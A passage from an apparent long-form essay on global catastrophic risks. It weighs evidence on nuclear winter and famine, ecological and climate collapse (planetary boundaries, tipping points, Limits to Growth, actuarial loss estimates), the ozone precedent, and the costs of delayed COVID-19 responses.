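Both groups used the same climate model. When Reisner and colleagues started it with 5 million tonnes of soot at the greater height, they found much the same cooling as Mills and colleagues. The two groups agree fairly well about how the climate would respond to soot in the upper air, but disagree about whether the fires would put it there.

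### How high the soot rises

Height matters because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, while soot in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years. In the Los Alamos simulation, 78% of the low-lying soot had gone after two months. The stratosphere begins at 16 km or more over northern India and Pakistan, compared with about 11 km over Hamburg, so even the soot in Mills and colleagues' study had further to rise. They expected sunlight to warm the black particles and lift them into the stratosphere. Wildfire smoke has risen in this way, but Scouras and colleagues describe the process as still poorly understood.

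Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen criticised the Los Alamos study in 2019. They argued that the suburb it simulated had too little fuel to produce a firestorm, and that the densest parts of Indian and Pakistani cities hold more than ten times as much. Reisner and colleagues had also assumed dry, stable air. In moist air, water condenses in the rising smoke, forming clouds and releasing heat that lifts the smoke further. Such clouds helped carry wildfire smoke from British Columbia into the stratosphere in 2017. The simulated fire also lasted only 40 minutes, whereas Hiroshima burned for hours.

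In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in cities built mainly of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. In new simulations, four times as much fuel only doubled the soot, and about 70 times as much raised it sixfold, because the fires ran short of oxygen. They also pointed out that they had counted all the burned fuel as soot, which probably overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. They agreed that the effect of clouds needs more research, since rain from the same clouds would remove some of the smoke.

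The reply makes a stronger case about how much soot the fires would produce than about how high it would rise. Multiplying 3.7 million tonnes by six gives about 22 million, and dividing that by 10 to 100 leaves between 0.2 and 2.2 million tonnes. Even if all of it reached the stratosphere, that would be less than half of what Mills and colleagues assumed. But the laboratory still had not simulated a firestorm in moist air, the case its critics most wanted to see.

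Researchers at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, repeated the exercise with different models in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, published in 2020. ZME Science reports that they found global cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs started fires in dense urban areas, and little or none if the fires were in suburbs. The cooling was about as strong as in Mills and colleagues' study but did not last as long. This suggests that the amount of fuel explains much, but not all, of the original disagreement, because Reisner and colleagues still doubt that dense concrete cities would burn well.

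Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists are divided by employer, in that university researchers tend to predict severe cooling while the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in a usable nuclear force, play it down. That fits Los Alamos better than it fits Livermore's 2020 result. The university researchers have commitments too, since Robock and colleagues openly campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. A more useful question is whether others can check the work. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, complains that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, but also that most of the other studies come from a small number of people and reuse the same few climate simulations.

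### What two official reviews can settle

The National Academies committee did not side with either camp. It ran no models and did not link its four scenarios to specific outcomes, so its report contains no estimate of cooling or deaths. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know least about the fires and their smoke, how ecosystems would respond, and how people would behave. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming.

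The committee did not assess radioactive fallout because Congress asked only about other effects. Robock and colleagues have not analysed it either, though they expect it to do most of its harm near the targets. This gap matters most for a war aimed at missile silos. Such a war would involve explosions close to the ground, which throw up the most radioactive debris, but there is little to burn around silos in open country. It might therefore cool the Earth only slightly and still contaminate a great deal of farmland downwind.

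The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, its first study of the subject since 1988. The panel invited contributions from researchers, including the review Jehn published in February 2026. Ross expects the panel's report in 2027. The panel may be able to judge which studies deserve more trust, but new measurements of how modern cities burn would probably do more to end the dispute.

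### From cold to famine

Even a drop of 1 or 2°C can damage crops by bringing frost. In Mills and colleagues' simulation, killing frosts shorten the growing season by up to 40 days across the world's farming regions for several years. In a 2020 study of the same war, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues calculated that the world's combined harvest of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. Reserves and trade could cover most of the shortage in the first year. By the fifth year, the supply of maize and wheat would be down by more than 20% in 71 countries, home to 1.3 billion people.

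Xia and colleagues extended this analysis to larger wars and added livestock and fishing. Every case except the worst is a war between India and Pakistan. The last column shows what share of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would be without food.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
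| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

To get the last two columns, Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the crops now grown for livestock. They then calculated how many people each country could feed at about 1,900 calories a day, and counted everyone else as getting no food.

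The assumption that all trade would end is pessimistic. Countries that import much of their food would go hungry without trade even in normal sunlight, so the cold does not account for all of these deaths. Other assumptions are too optimistic. No government could ration so exactly, and people left to starve would try to take food from the others. The estimates also leave out the loss of fertiliser, fuel, seeds and spare parts, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer. According to one study that Jehn cites, shortages of fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut production by as much as 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cold. No one has tested the crop models in such dim light. Researchers in Pennsylvania have begun growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions, but they have not finished.

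Famine shrinks more slowly than the amount of soot. With 47 million tonnes of soot, less than a third of the amount in the worst case, nearly half as many people would be without food. So if Xia and colleagues had overstated the soot from an American–Russian war threefold, their method would still put the number of people without food at around 2.5 billion. The famine would mostly disappear only if hardly any soot reached the stratosphere. Reisner's simulations of 100-kiloton bombs over Los Angeles and Chicago did not produce a firestorm, but even he doesn't rule out a serious effect on the climate. He estimated in 2019 that it would take attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in one region.

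### Feeding people without normal harvests

Whether people starve also depends on what they do after the war. Jehn cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, who assumed that trade continued and that countries adapted quickly on a large scale. They concluded that the world might prevent most, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. Farmers could plant hardier crops closer to the equator and build simple greenhouses. Coastal countries could grow seaweed, which tolerates low light. Factories could raise edible microbes in tanks, which need no sunlight. Fishing would help much less, because colder, darker seas would grow less of the algae that fish ultimately depend on, and fleets have already overfished many stocks.

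Jehn is hopeful about the technology and finds nothing in physics or present-day engineering that would stop humanity from producing enough food in a nuclear winter. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes these foods, helped to write his review. The world's food stocks would last about nine months, which gives people some time to begin. Xia and colleagues are more doubtful, because farmers would have only a few months to find suitable seeds, fertiliser and labour, and to learn to grow unfamiliar crops.

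Jehn agrees that cooperation would be the hardest part. In 2007 and 2008, several governments restricted rice exports to protect their own people. Prices soared and other countries imposed their own restrictions, although there was no great shortage of rice. After a nuclear war the shortage would be real, some of the largest food exporters would be devastated, and sea ice might close ports such as those in the Yellow Sea. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which describes diets based on emergency foods for the 150-million-tonne case, lists the survival of industry, energy supplies and trade as major uncertainties. Complete success seems unlikely under those conditions. But trade would not have to survive everywhere to save hundreds of millions of lives, so the death toll for a given amount of soot probably lies between Rivers and colleagues' figure and Xia and colleagues'.

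### Whether civilisation would survive

Even Xia and colleagues' worst case falls well short of extinction. At most 1.4 billion people would be alive after two years, roughly the world's population in the 1870s, and more would die later as the cold continued. The United States, Russia and China would each lose over 90% of their people. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their current populations, because they normally export a great deal of food and the Southern Hemisphere's oceans would limit the cooling there.

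In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord says that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with present arsenals to human extinction, and no "solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". He gives this as one of his reasons for not rating the existential risk from nuclear war higher.

Ord's claim about extinction is well supported, because to cause extinction a nuclear winter would have to kill everyone, even in the places best able to feed people. His claim about civilisation has weaker support. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand have about 80 million people between them, with universities, power stations and mines, but they import much of their machinery and medicine and nearly all their electronics. Australia and New Zealand also import most of their liquid fuel. The three countries might keep simpler industry going, or lose it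 within a generation as machines wore out and hungry refugees arrived by sea. Nobody has modelled these outcomes in any detail.

Most nuclear wars would be much smaller than this. Suppose that half of all nuclear wars killing more than ten million people were between the largest nuclear powers, that half of those caused a severe winter, and that one in five of those winters brought down industry everywhere. Then one in 20 of the wars killing more than ten million people would end technological civilisation, at least for a time. That is half the one-in-ten fraction used earlier to estimate the risk to civilisation from forecasts of nuclear war. These fractions are guesses, and the one-in-five chance is the hardest to defend because no society has faced anything similar.

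The word "known" in Ord's statement is also important. The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks first described the atmospheric effects of smoke from a nuclear war in 1982. For 37 years after Hiroshima, governments had planned for nuclear war without knowing about what may be its deadliest effect. Researchers are still finding new effects. A study published in 2026 concluded that deeper ground frost would probably cut off drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Most climate simulations of nuclear war also stop after 15 to 20 years, although parts of the ocean might take centuries to recover. An undiscovered effect would have to be extraordinarily severe to kill everyone, but it could much more easily cause a struggling society to collapse.

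### Larger arsenals

Ord's reassurance applies only to present arsenals, which he thinks will most likely grow, perhaps greatly. But the harm from a war would grow more slowly than the number of warheads. In Xia and colleagues' scenarios, doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 raises the soot by only about a quarter, presumably because the first weapons hit the cities with the most to burn. The National Academies committee adds that the dimming of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. Researchers who modelled nuclear winter in the 1980s, when arsenals were at their peak, did not show that it would kill everyone.

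Growth in nuclear arsenals is more worrying for the countries that might otherwise escape. In all four of the National Academies' scenarios, every explosion is in the Northern Hemisphere. A country with few warheads would probably save them for its main enemies, but one with thousands to spare could also target those enemies' allies. Australia is an American ally, and bombs on Sydney and Melbourne would do far more damage to the survivors' industry than the same number added to an attack on Russia or the United States.

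## Whether ecological damage could bring civilisation down

A nuclear war could ruin harvests within a year, while the damage people do to the climate and to other living things builds up over decades. This gives societies time to respond, but also lets them delay. People who warn of ecological collapse often treat three claims as one: that the damage is severe and growing, that it could bring down industrial society, and that industrial society would then never return. The evidence for the first claim is very strong. There is much less evidence that the damage could cause a worldwide collapse, and hardly any that such a collapse would be permanent.

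### Seven of nine boundaries crossed

In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed nine *planetary boundaries*, which are safe limits for Earth processes on which human societies depend. For each process they chose a measurable quantity and judged how far it could move from the conditions of the past 12,000 years, in which farming and cities arose, before the risk of serious disruption began to rise. They set the climate limit at 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, with high risk starting at 450. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* reports that the level had reached 423 by the 2025 assessment and that species are dying out at ten times the safe rate.

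The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's annual *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that people have pushed seven of the nine processes past their limits. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) lists them as climate change, the decline of species and ecosystems, land clearing, changes to fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic substances such as plastics, and ocean acidification, which was added in 2025. All seven are at their worst recorded levels. The ozone layer and the level of fine particles in the air are still within their limits, and both have improved over the past decade.

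Civilisation can cross a planetary boundary without immediately collapsing. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and since then the world's population has grown from about five billion to more than eight billion, with longer lives on average. The limit may still be right, because crossing it raises the risk of harm without making harm certain, and some effects take centuries to appear. But the number of boundaries crossed, now seven, doesn't measure how close civilisation is to collapse. Critics at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes, including land use and fresh water, have no global threshold at all. Draining a river basin, for example, mainly hurts the people who depend on it. The case for a global limit is much stronger for the climate, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole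 atmosphere.

### Where emissions and temperatures are heading

The first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than the pre-industrial average, and the past four years have been the four warmest on record (World Meteorological Organization, *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase*, 2026). A very strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, will probably make 2027 hotter still.

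In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer keep long-term warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that people emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

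Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the world would warm by 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or by 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had lowered the estimate for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, but the estimate did not drop again in 2026.

Warming of that size could push several Earth systems past a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* gives the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, the major ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest as examples. An international team led from the University of Exeter judged in October 2025 that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. The West Antarctic ice sheet would take centuries or longer to melt, so coastal cities would be lost but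 their inhabitants would have generations to move. A shutdown of the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe is more worrying, because it could happen over decades and would shift the tropical rains on which hundreds of millions of farmers rely.

### How damage might turn into collapse

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) contains the fullest argument that ecological damage could end in collapse. Luke Kemp, the historian of collapsed societies, wrote it with Rockström and others. They complain that scientists have neglected the worst cases, partly from a habit of avoiding drama. They call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme", and define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They give no probability for collapse, but claim that several routes to it are plausible and that hardly anyone has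 studied them.

Ecological damage would threaten civilisation most directly through hunger. A country with a bad harvest can import food only if other countries have some to sell, so the danger is that several farming regions fail in the same year. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four leading maize regions, which puts the chance of losing more than a tenth of production at 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. A loss of that size is close to the 12% fall in staple crops that researchers calculated for a small nuclear war, though the study covers only maize, and at 4°C it would recur almost every year. But farmers would have most of a century to change their crops and planting dates, and governments could build up stocks. Export bans like those of 2007 and 2008 could still turn a shortage into a famine. The victims would mostly be in poor importing countries, while the big exporters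 would keep enough food to sustain their industry.

Heat can also kill directly. Sweating stops cooling the body when the air is hot and humid enough, and physiologists have found that even healthy young adults begin to overheat in conditions that already occur in parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf. Kemp and colleagues mapped the places where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C. These places now make up 0.8% of the world's land and have about 30 million inhabitants, but could have two billion by around 2070 if emissions are high and the population grows fast. People can survive in such places, as 30 million already do, but outdoor work would become dangerous for much of the year, and a long power cut during a heatwave could kill a great many people in a single city. Canada, northern Europe and most of Russia would stay well below such temperatures, so heat alone could not stop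 industry everywhere.

People may migrate to escape hunger or heat, and governments may fight over water and land. The evidence is mixed. Kemp and colleagues call the link between climate and conflict complicated, and think the risk is greatest where ethnic conflict already exists. Some places will lose their populations whatever happens elsewhere. Health Policy Watch quotes UNEP's warning that on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun". This is a disaster for the islanders, but their countries are small and losing them would not bring down others.

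The greater danger is that climate stress sets nuclear powers against each other. India and Pakistan, for example, share rivers fed by Himalayan glaciers. Suppose that such stress raised the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a fifth, and that one such catastrophe in ten ended civilisation. The risk to civilisation would then rise by about half a percentage point per century using the expert forecasts from the 2024 survey of nuclear risk, or about a tenth of a point using the superforecasters' figures. Ord also puts the total existential risk from climate change at a tenth of a point, though he counts only permanent losses. Nobody has measured how much climate change affects the chance of nuclear war, but this could well matter more than any direct effect of the heat.

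Banks and governments might fail too. Insurers could refuse to cover coastal property, which would then lose its value and bring down the banks that had lent against it. Governments could borrow to rebuild until nobody would lend to them. Kemp and colleagues cite the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 as an example of failures that spread across countries together. It is somewhat reassuring that the world economy was growing again by 2010. To destroy industrial society, financial crises would have to be far deeper and keep arriving before economies had recovered from the last one.

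The most extreme route is warming that causes more warming. Thawing Arctic soils release carbon dioxide and methane, and drought and fire can make forests release more carbon than they absorb. Such feedbacks would make warming continue without limit only if each degree caused at least one more. If each degree caused a further 0.2°C, one degree of initial warming would grow to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25°C. Estimates for Arctic soils are far below the threshold for unlimited warming, and most put the extra warming this century at no more than a few tenths of a degree.

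The risk from clouds is harder to dismiss. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which the low clouds over subtropical oceans break up at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding about 8°C of warming. 潘 (2026) reports in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* that the level was 426.8 parts per million in 2025, after rising by 2.8 in a year. At that pace it would be about 640 in 2100 and would not reach 1,200 until about 2300. Emissions would have to be far above their present course for the world to approach the threshold by the end of this century, which Kemp and colleagues say could happen.

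### The Limits to Growth

An older argument for collapse starts from economic growth instead of the climate. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources.

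In the model's standard run, industry uses up the richest ores and fuels first. Getting at the rest takes more and more machinery, so less is left to replace worn-out factories or support farming. Industrial output, food and finally population fall during the twenty-first century. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources, the economy grew for longer, but pollution then made it collapse. The economy avoided collapse in runs where people stabilised their numbers and limited industrial growth early enough.

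Several researchers have since compared the model with real-world data. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run well. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that newer data best fitted two other runs. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse. The other assumes very rapid technical progress, and growth slows or reverses without a collapse. A 2023 recalibration by Arjuna Nebel and colleagues moved the peaks somewhat but still showed a decline.

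The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The runs rise together until about 2020, so data from before then can hardly distinguish growth that will continue from growth that is about to reverse. Herrington's two best matches, for example, end very differently. Economists have also complained since the 1970s that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price goes up, and people look for more copper or use something else. Meadows and colleagues thought such reactions would come too late if the harm was slow to appear. They were largely wrong about metals, whose known reserves have mostly grown, but their argument applies well to carbon dioxide, since most emitters pay nothing for the damage it does.

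### The actuaries' halved economy

In January 2025, Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, whose members assess risk for insurers and pension funds, published *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), which actuaries wrote with climate scientists from Exeter. The institute's summary warns that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090 unless governments act immediately.

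According to the professional body IEMA, the actuaries reached the 50% figure by assuming 3°C of warming by 2100 and using a "reverse stress test". This method starts with a ruinous loss and works out what could cause it, whereas an ordinary forecast starts with a hazard and estimates the loss. The method gave a wide range of possible losses, and the actuaries argued that it was prudent to take the highest. This is sensible for an insurer that has to stay solvent even in a bad year, but it means that 50% is a loss to guard against rather than the expected loss.

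Economists usually get much lower figures. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, cite projected losses of 2% to 15% of world output in 2100. Trust and colleagues object that such projections leave out tipping points, migration, war and damage to health. They are right, but the omissions show only that 15% may be too low, not that 50% is about right. Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan* reports that a British financial forum has since called a 15 to 20% contraction over five years plausible.

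Even a 50% loss would not necessarily mean collapse. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be nearly three times its present size by 2080, and losing half would still leave it about one and a half times as large as now. Over several decades, most countries could probably absorb such a loss and keep their factories and universities. The same loss within five years would be far worse than the Great Depression and might well bring down governments, so the speed of the decline matters at least as much as its size.

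### Reasons to expect civilisation to cope

Many of the most frightening studies use an emissions pathway called RCP 8.5, the highest of four that climate scientists adopted as standard cases. Each is numbered by the extra heating it would produce in 2100, in watts per square metre. Ord says it is now clear that the world is not on RCP 8.5 and is heading somewhere between the two lowest pathways. The estimate of two billion people in extreme heat depends on the second-highest scenario in use, which Burgess and colleagues say assumes a world in 2100 that still relies on coal and has no climate policy. According to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, scientists thought before the Paris Agreement of 2015 that warming could reach 5°C. The outlook has improved since then, but by less than the difference between 5°C and 2.8°C, because the first figure was the top of a range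 and the second is a central estimate.

Scientists also have a better estimate of *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds add an amount that is hard to determine. For forty years the likely range stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C, until the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C. Ord concludes that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote his book. He distinguishes lower emissions, which people achieved by their own efforts, from the new sensitivity figures, which only showed that the danger had always been smaller than feared.

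Societies also adapt. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Before Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, the government moved more than two million people to shelters, and fewer than 30 people died in the country. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in an essay of October 2025 that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise". He stressed that direct deaths from natural disasters had fallen by 90% in a century, to between 40,000 and 50,000 a year. The world's population roughly quadrupled over that time, so the average person's risk of dying this way fell by more than 97%.

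Those numbers leave out most deaths from heat, which are less visible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Europe alone had more than 60,000 heat-related deaths a year in three of the last four years. Bangladesh also had warning, help and neighbours that were not in trouble at the same time. Countries might not have these if several harvests failed. The evidence still strongly supports Gates's conclusion that people will survive, but that doesn't settle whether industrial society might collapse in some regions or, in a bad enough case, in all of them.

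Burgess and colleagues think a collapse is unlikely because people will be richer. Even in the gloomiest standard economic scenario, income per person more than doubles by 2100 in most countries, and a 15% loss would still leave it about 70% above today's level. They also warn that predictions of doom do harm, since fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s led several governments to sterilise people by force. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worry that talk of an endgame will make people give up. The harm that warnings might do is a good reason to word them carefully, but it isn't evidence about how likely a collapse is.

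### Rarer extremes

Under the IPCC's narrower range, very high sensitivities are less likely but still possible. The old range implied about a one in six chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. The IPCC now gives a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C. A skewed bell curve fitted to the new figures gives about a 9% chance of more than 4.5°C. On the same curve, the chance of more than 6°C is a little over 1%, down from around 6% under the old range. Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance of more than 4.5°C, which fits the old range much better than the new one.

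How much the world warms depends on emissions and climate sensitivity. For a middling emissions pathway that Burgess and colleagues consider a plausible high case, the IPCC's 90% range for warming by 2100 is 2.1 to 3.5°C. If the odds follow a bell curve around 2.7°C, there is about a 1 in 4 chance of passing 3°C, which Kemp and colleagues call extreme, and roughly a 1 in 250 chance of passing 4°C. For warming above 4°C to account for all of Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate, about a quarter of those cases would have to end in existential catastrophe. That seems too many, given how much of the world would still be able to grow food.

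The 1 in 250 holds only if the models are right. ÓhÉigeartaigh accepts that the narrower range makes catastrophe less likely but notes that feedbacks and tipping points are still very uncertain. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the models miss some strong feedback, and a 1 in 10 chance that warming would then pass 4°C, that adds another 1 in 200 to the risk, which is more than the models' own figure. Better science has therefore reduced the calculated risk, and much of the remaining risk comes from possible errors in the calculation. Warming would also continue after 2100 if emissions did.

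Kemp and colleagues accept that the highest emissions pathways look unlikely, but argue that a disaster doesn't depend on them. Their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) divides the danger into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. They calculate that even if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 5%.

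That sum assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But high emissions would probably not cause one if the Earth responded mildly and societies were sturdy. If a catastrophe required failures in two layers at once, the chance would be about 0.1%, fifty times lower. Kemp and colleagues rightly point out that the layers are not independent, since severe impacts make societies more fragile, which would raise that figure. They chose the 99% as an illustration and did not measure it. The example is useful for showing that moderate warming could end badly in a fragile world, but it can't show how likely that is.

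### Whether a collapse would last

Even if climate change could cause a collapse, it would take a further argument to show that industry would never return. The damage would last a long time, since a good part of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for thousands of years and lost species would not come back. Survivors might have to farm in a less stable climate than the one in which agriculture began.

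But the collapse of industry would end most emissions. Temperatures would probably rise by a few tenths of a degree as the haze from burning coal cleared, and then roughly level off. The survivors would live in a hotter world whose climate was changing more slowly, with large areas of Canada, Russia and northern Europe fit for crops. Whether they could rebuild there would also depend on other things, such as how much easily mined fuel and metal earlier generations had left.

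Climate change could do more lasting harm in combination with another disaster. Kemp and colleagues call this a *latent risk*, one that stays dormant until conditions change. A country that could cope with poor harvests in peacetime might not manage after a nuclear war. They also give the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which governments might one day try. The particles fall out within a year or two, so they would need constant replacement. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, decades of suppressed warming would arrive within a few years, when people were least able to deal with it.

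### Why the ozone layer was easier to save than the climate

Governments have already dealt with one planetary danger in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. They tightened it repeatedly until it banned almost all CFC production. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

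In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world that kept using more and more CFCs, and two-thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. The Montreal Protocol is therefore the best evidence that governments can act on a scientific warning before most of the harm arrives. But they took thirteen years to act, and they were lucky that manufacturers had used chlorine instead of bromine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that with bromine, severe ozone holes would have opened all over the world in the 1970s, before anybody knew what to look for.

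Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to cut than CFCs were, mainly because people depend much more on fossil fuels. A few dozen companies made CFCs, the largest of them could sell the substitutes, and most customers hardly noticed the change. Fossil fuels still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, through power stations, furnaces and vehicles that last for decades, and some countries' economies depend on exporting them. Each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, which tempts governments to leave the effort to others. The Montreal Protocol countered this temptation by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and by paying poorer countries to switch. The Paris Agreement lets each government choose its target and has no penalty for missing it.

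The ozone hole also seemed more urgent than warming has. It appeared suddenly in satellite pictures, and skin cancer frightened voters in rich countries, whereas warming has been gradual and its worst effects fall on poorer and younger people. UNEP calculates that the world would have to cut emissions by 5.7% a year until 2035 to keep peak warming below 1.8°C, but emissions have not yet clearly begun to fall.

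The difference in the cost of substitutes is shrinking. In 1987 the makers of CFCs had substitutes within reach, while the alternatives to coal were expensive. Solar and wind power have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. In many places they are now the cheapest way to generate electricity, so governments there can cut emissions without asking citizens to pay more. Trade penalties are also starting to appear. In 2026 the European Union began to apply a carbon charge to imported steel, cement and a few other goods.

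## Why the world responds slowly to pandemics, and what that shows

Governments took thirteen years to act on the warning about the ozone layer and still had time to save it. A new disease can cross the world in weeks, so a delay of a few days can lead to thousands more deaths. Most governments acted late against COVID-19, some several times, and about 22 million people died. Pessimists take this as evidence that humanity would fail against something worse. But scientists produced vaccines in under a year, and the response to a disease that killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected may not predict the response to a much deadlier one.

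### What a week's delay costs

If infections grow at a constant rate r per day, they double about every 0.69/r days. In *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe*, Dye, Cheng and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to the deaths in 24 countries and found an average early growth rate of 0.28 per day, or a doubling every 2.5 days. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* gives the same doubling time for Hubei, the province where the pandemic began. After the European epidemics peaked, deaths fell much more slowly, halving about every 14 days.

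Suppose a country has 1,000 new infections a day, and its government could impose a lockdown that would halve that number every 14 days. If it acts now, about 24,000 people will have caught the disease by the end of the wave. If it waits a week, there will be about 7,000 new infections a day, and the total will be about 166,000. If one infected person in a hundred dies, the week's delay raises the death toll from about 240 to about 1,700. The country will also need about 39 days of lockdown to get back to 1,000 infections a day, so a government that waits a week to spare its economy may have to restrict it for that much longer.

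Real delays usually do less harm than this, because people start avoiding each other before their government tells them to. Across 30 European countries, Dye and colleagues found that the final death toll rose with roughly the two-thirds power of the deaths recorded by the time of lockdown. By that rule, a country with seven times as many deaths at lockdown would end up with about 3.7 times as many in total. The countries with fewer deaths had locked down earlier, and the virus had spread no more slowly there at first.

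### The lost month

Governments had plenty of warning that a pandemic was likely. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, to organise a review of the response to COVID-19. *COVID-19* (2021), the report of their Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, counts 16 reports since the 2009 influenza pandemic that called for better preparations. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations in those reports. The table shows how the outbreak unfolded.

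| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30–31 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan alert hospitals to an unexplained pneumonia, and the WHO hears of it within a day |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists make the virus's genome public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and Wuhan locks down |
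| 30 January | The WHO declares the emergency, with 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 known cases in 114 countries |

The panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before the WHO declared one. The larger delay came after the declaration. Although it was the WHO's highest level of alert, most governments did little until March, when their hospitals were already filling. The panel called February a lost month. It concluded that governments had not understood the threat, and that waiting to see how serious it was had seemed less costly than acting.

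Heather Hallett, chair of Britain's public inquiry, also called February 2020 a lost month in her November 2025 statement, *Module 2 Report*, and summed up the British response as "too little, too late". The government advised people to reduce contact on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett found that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by July.

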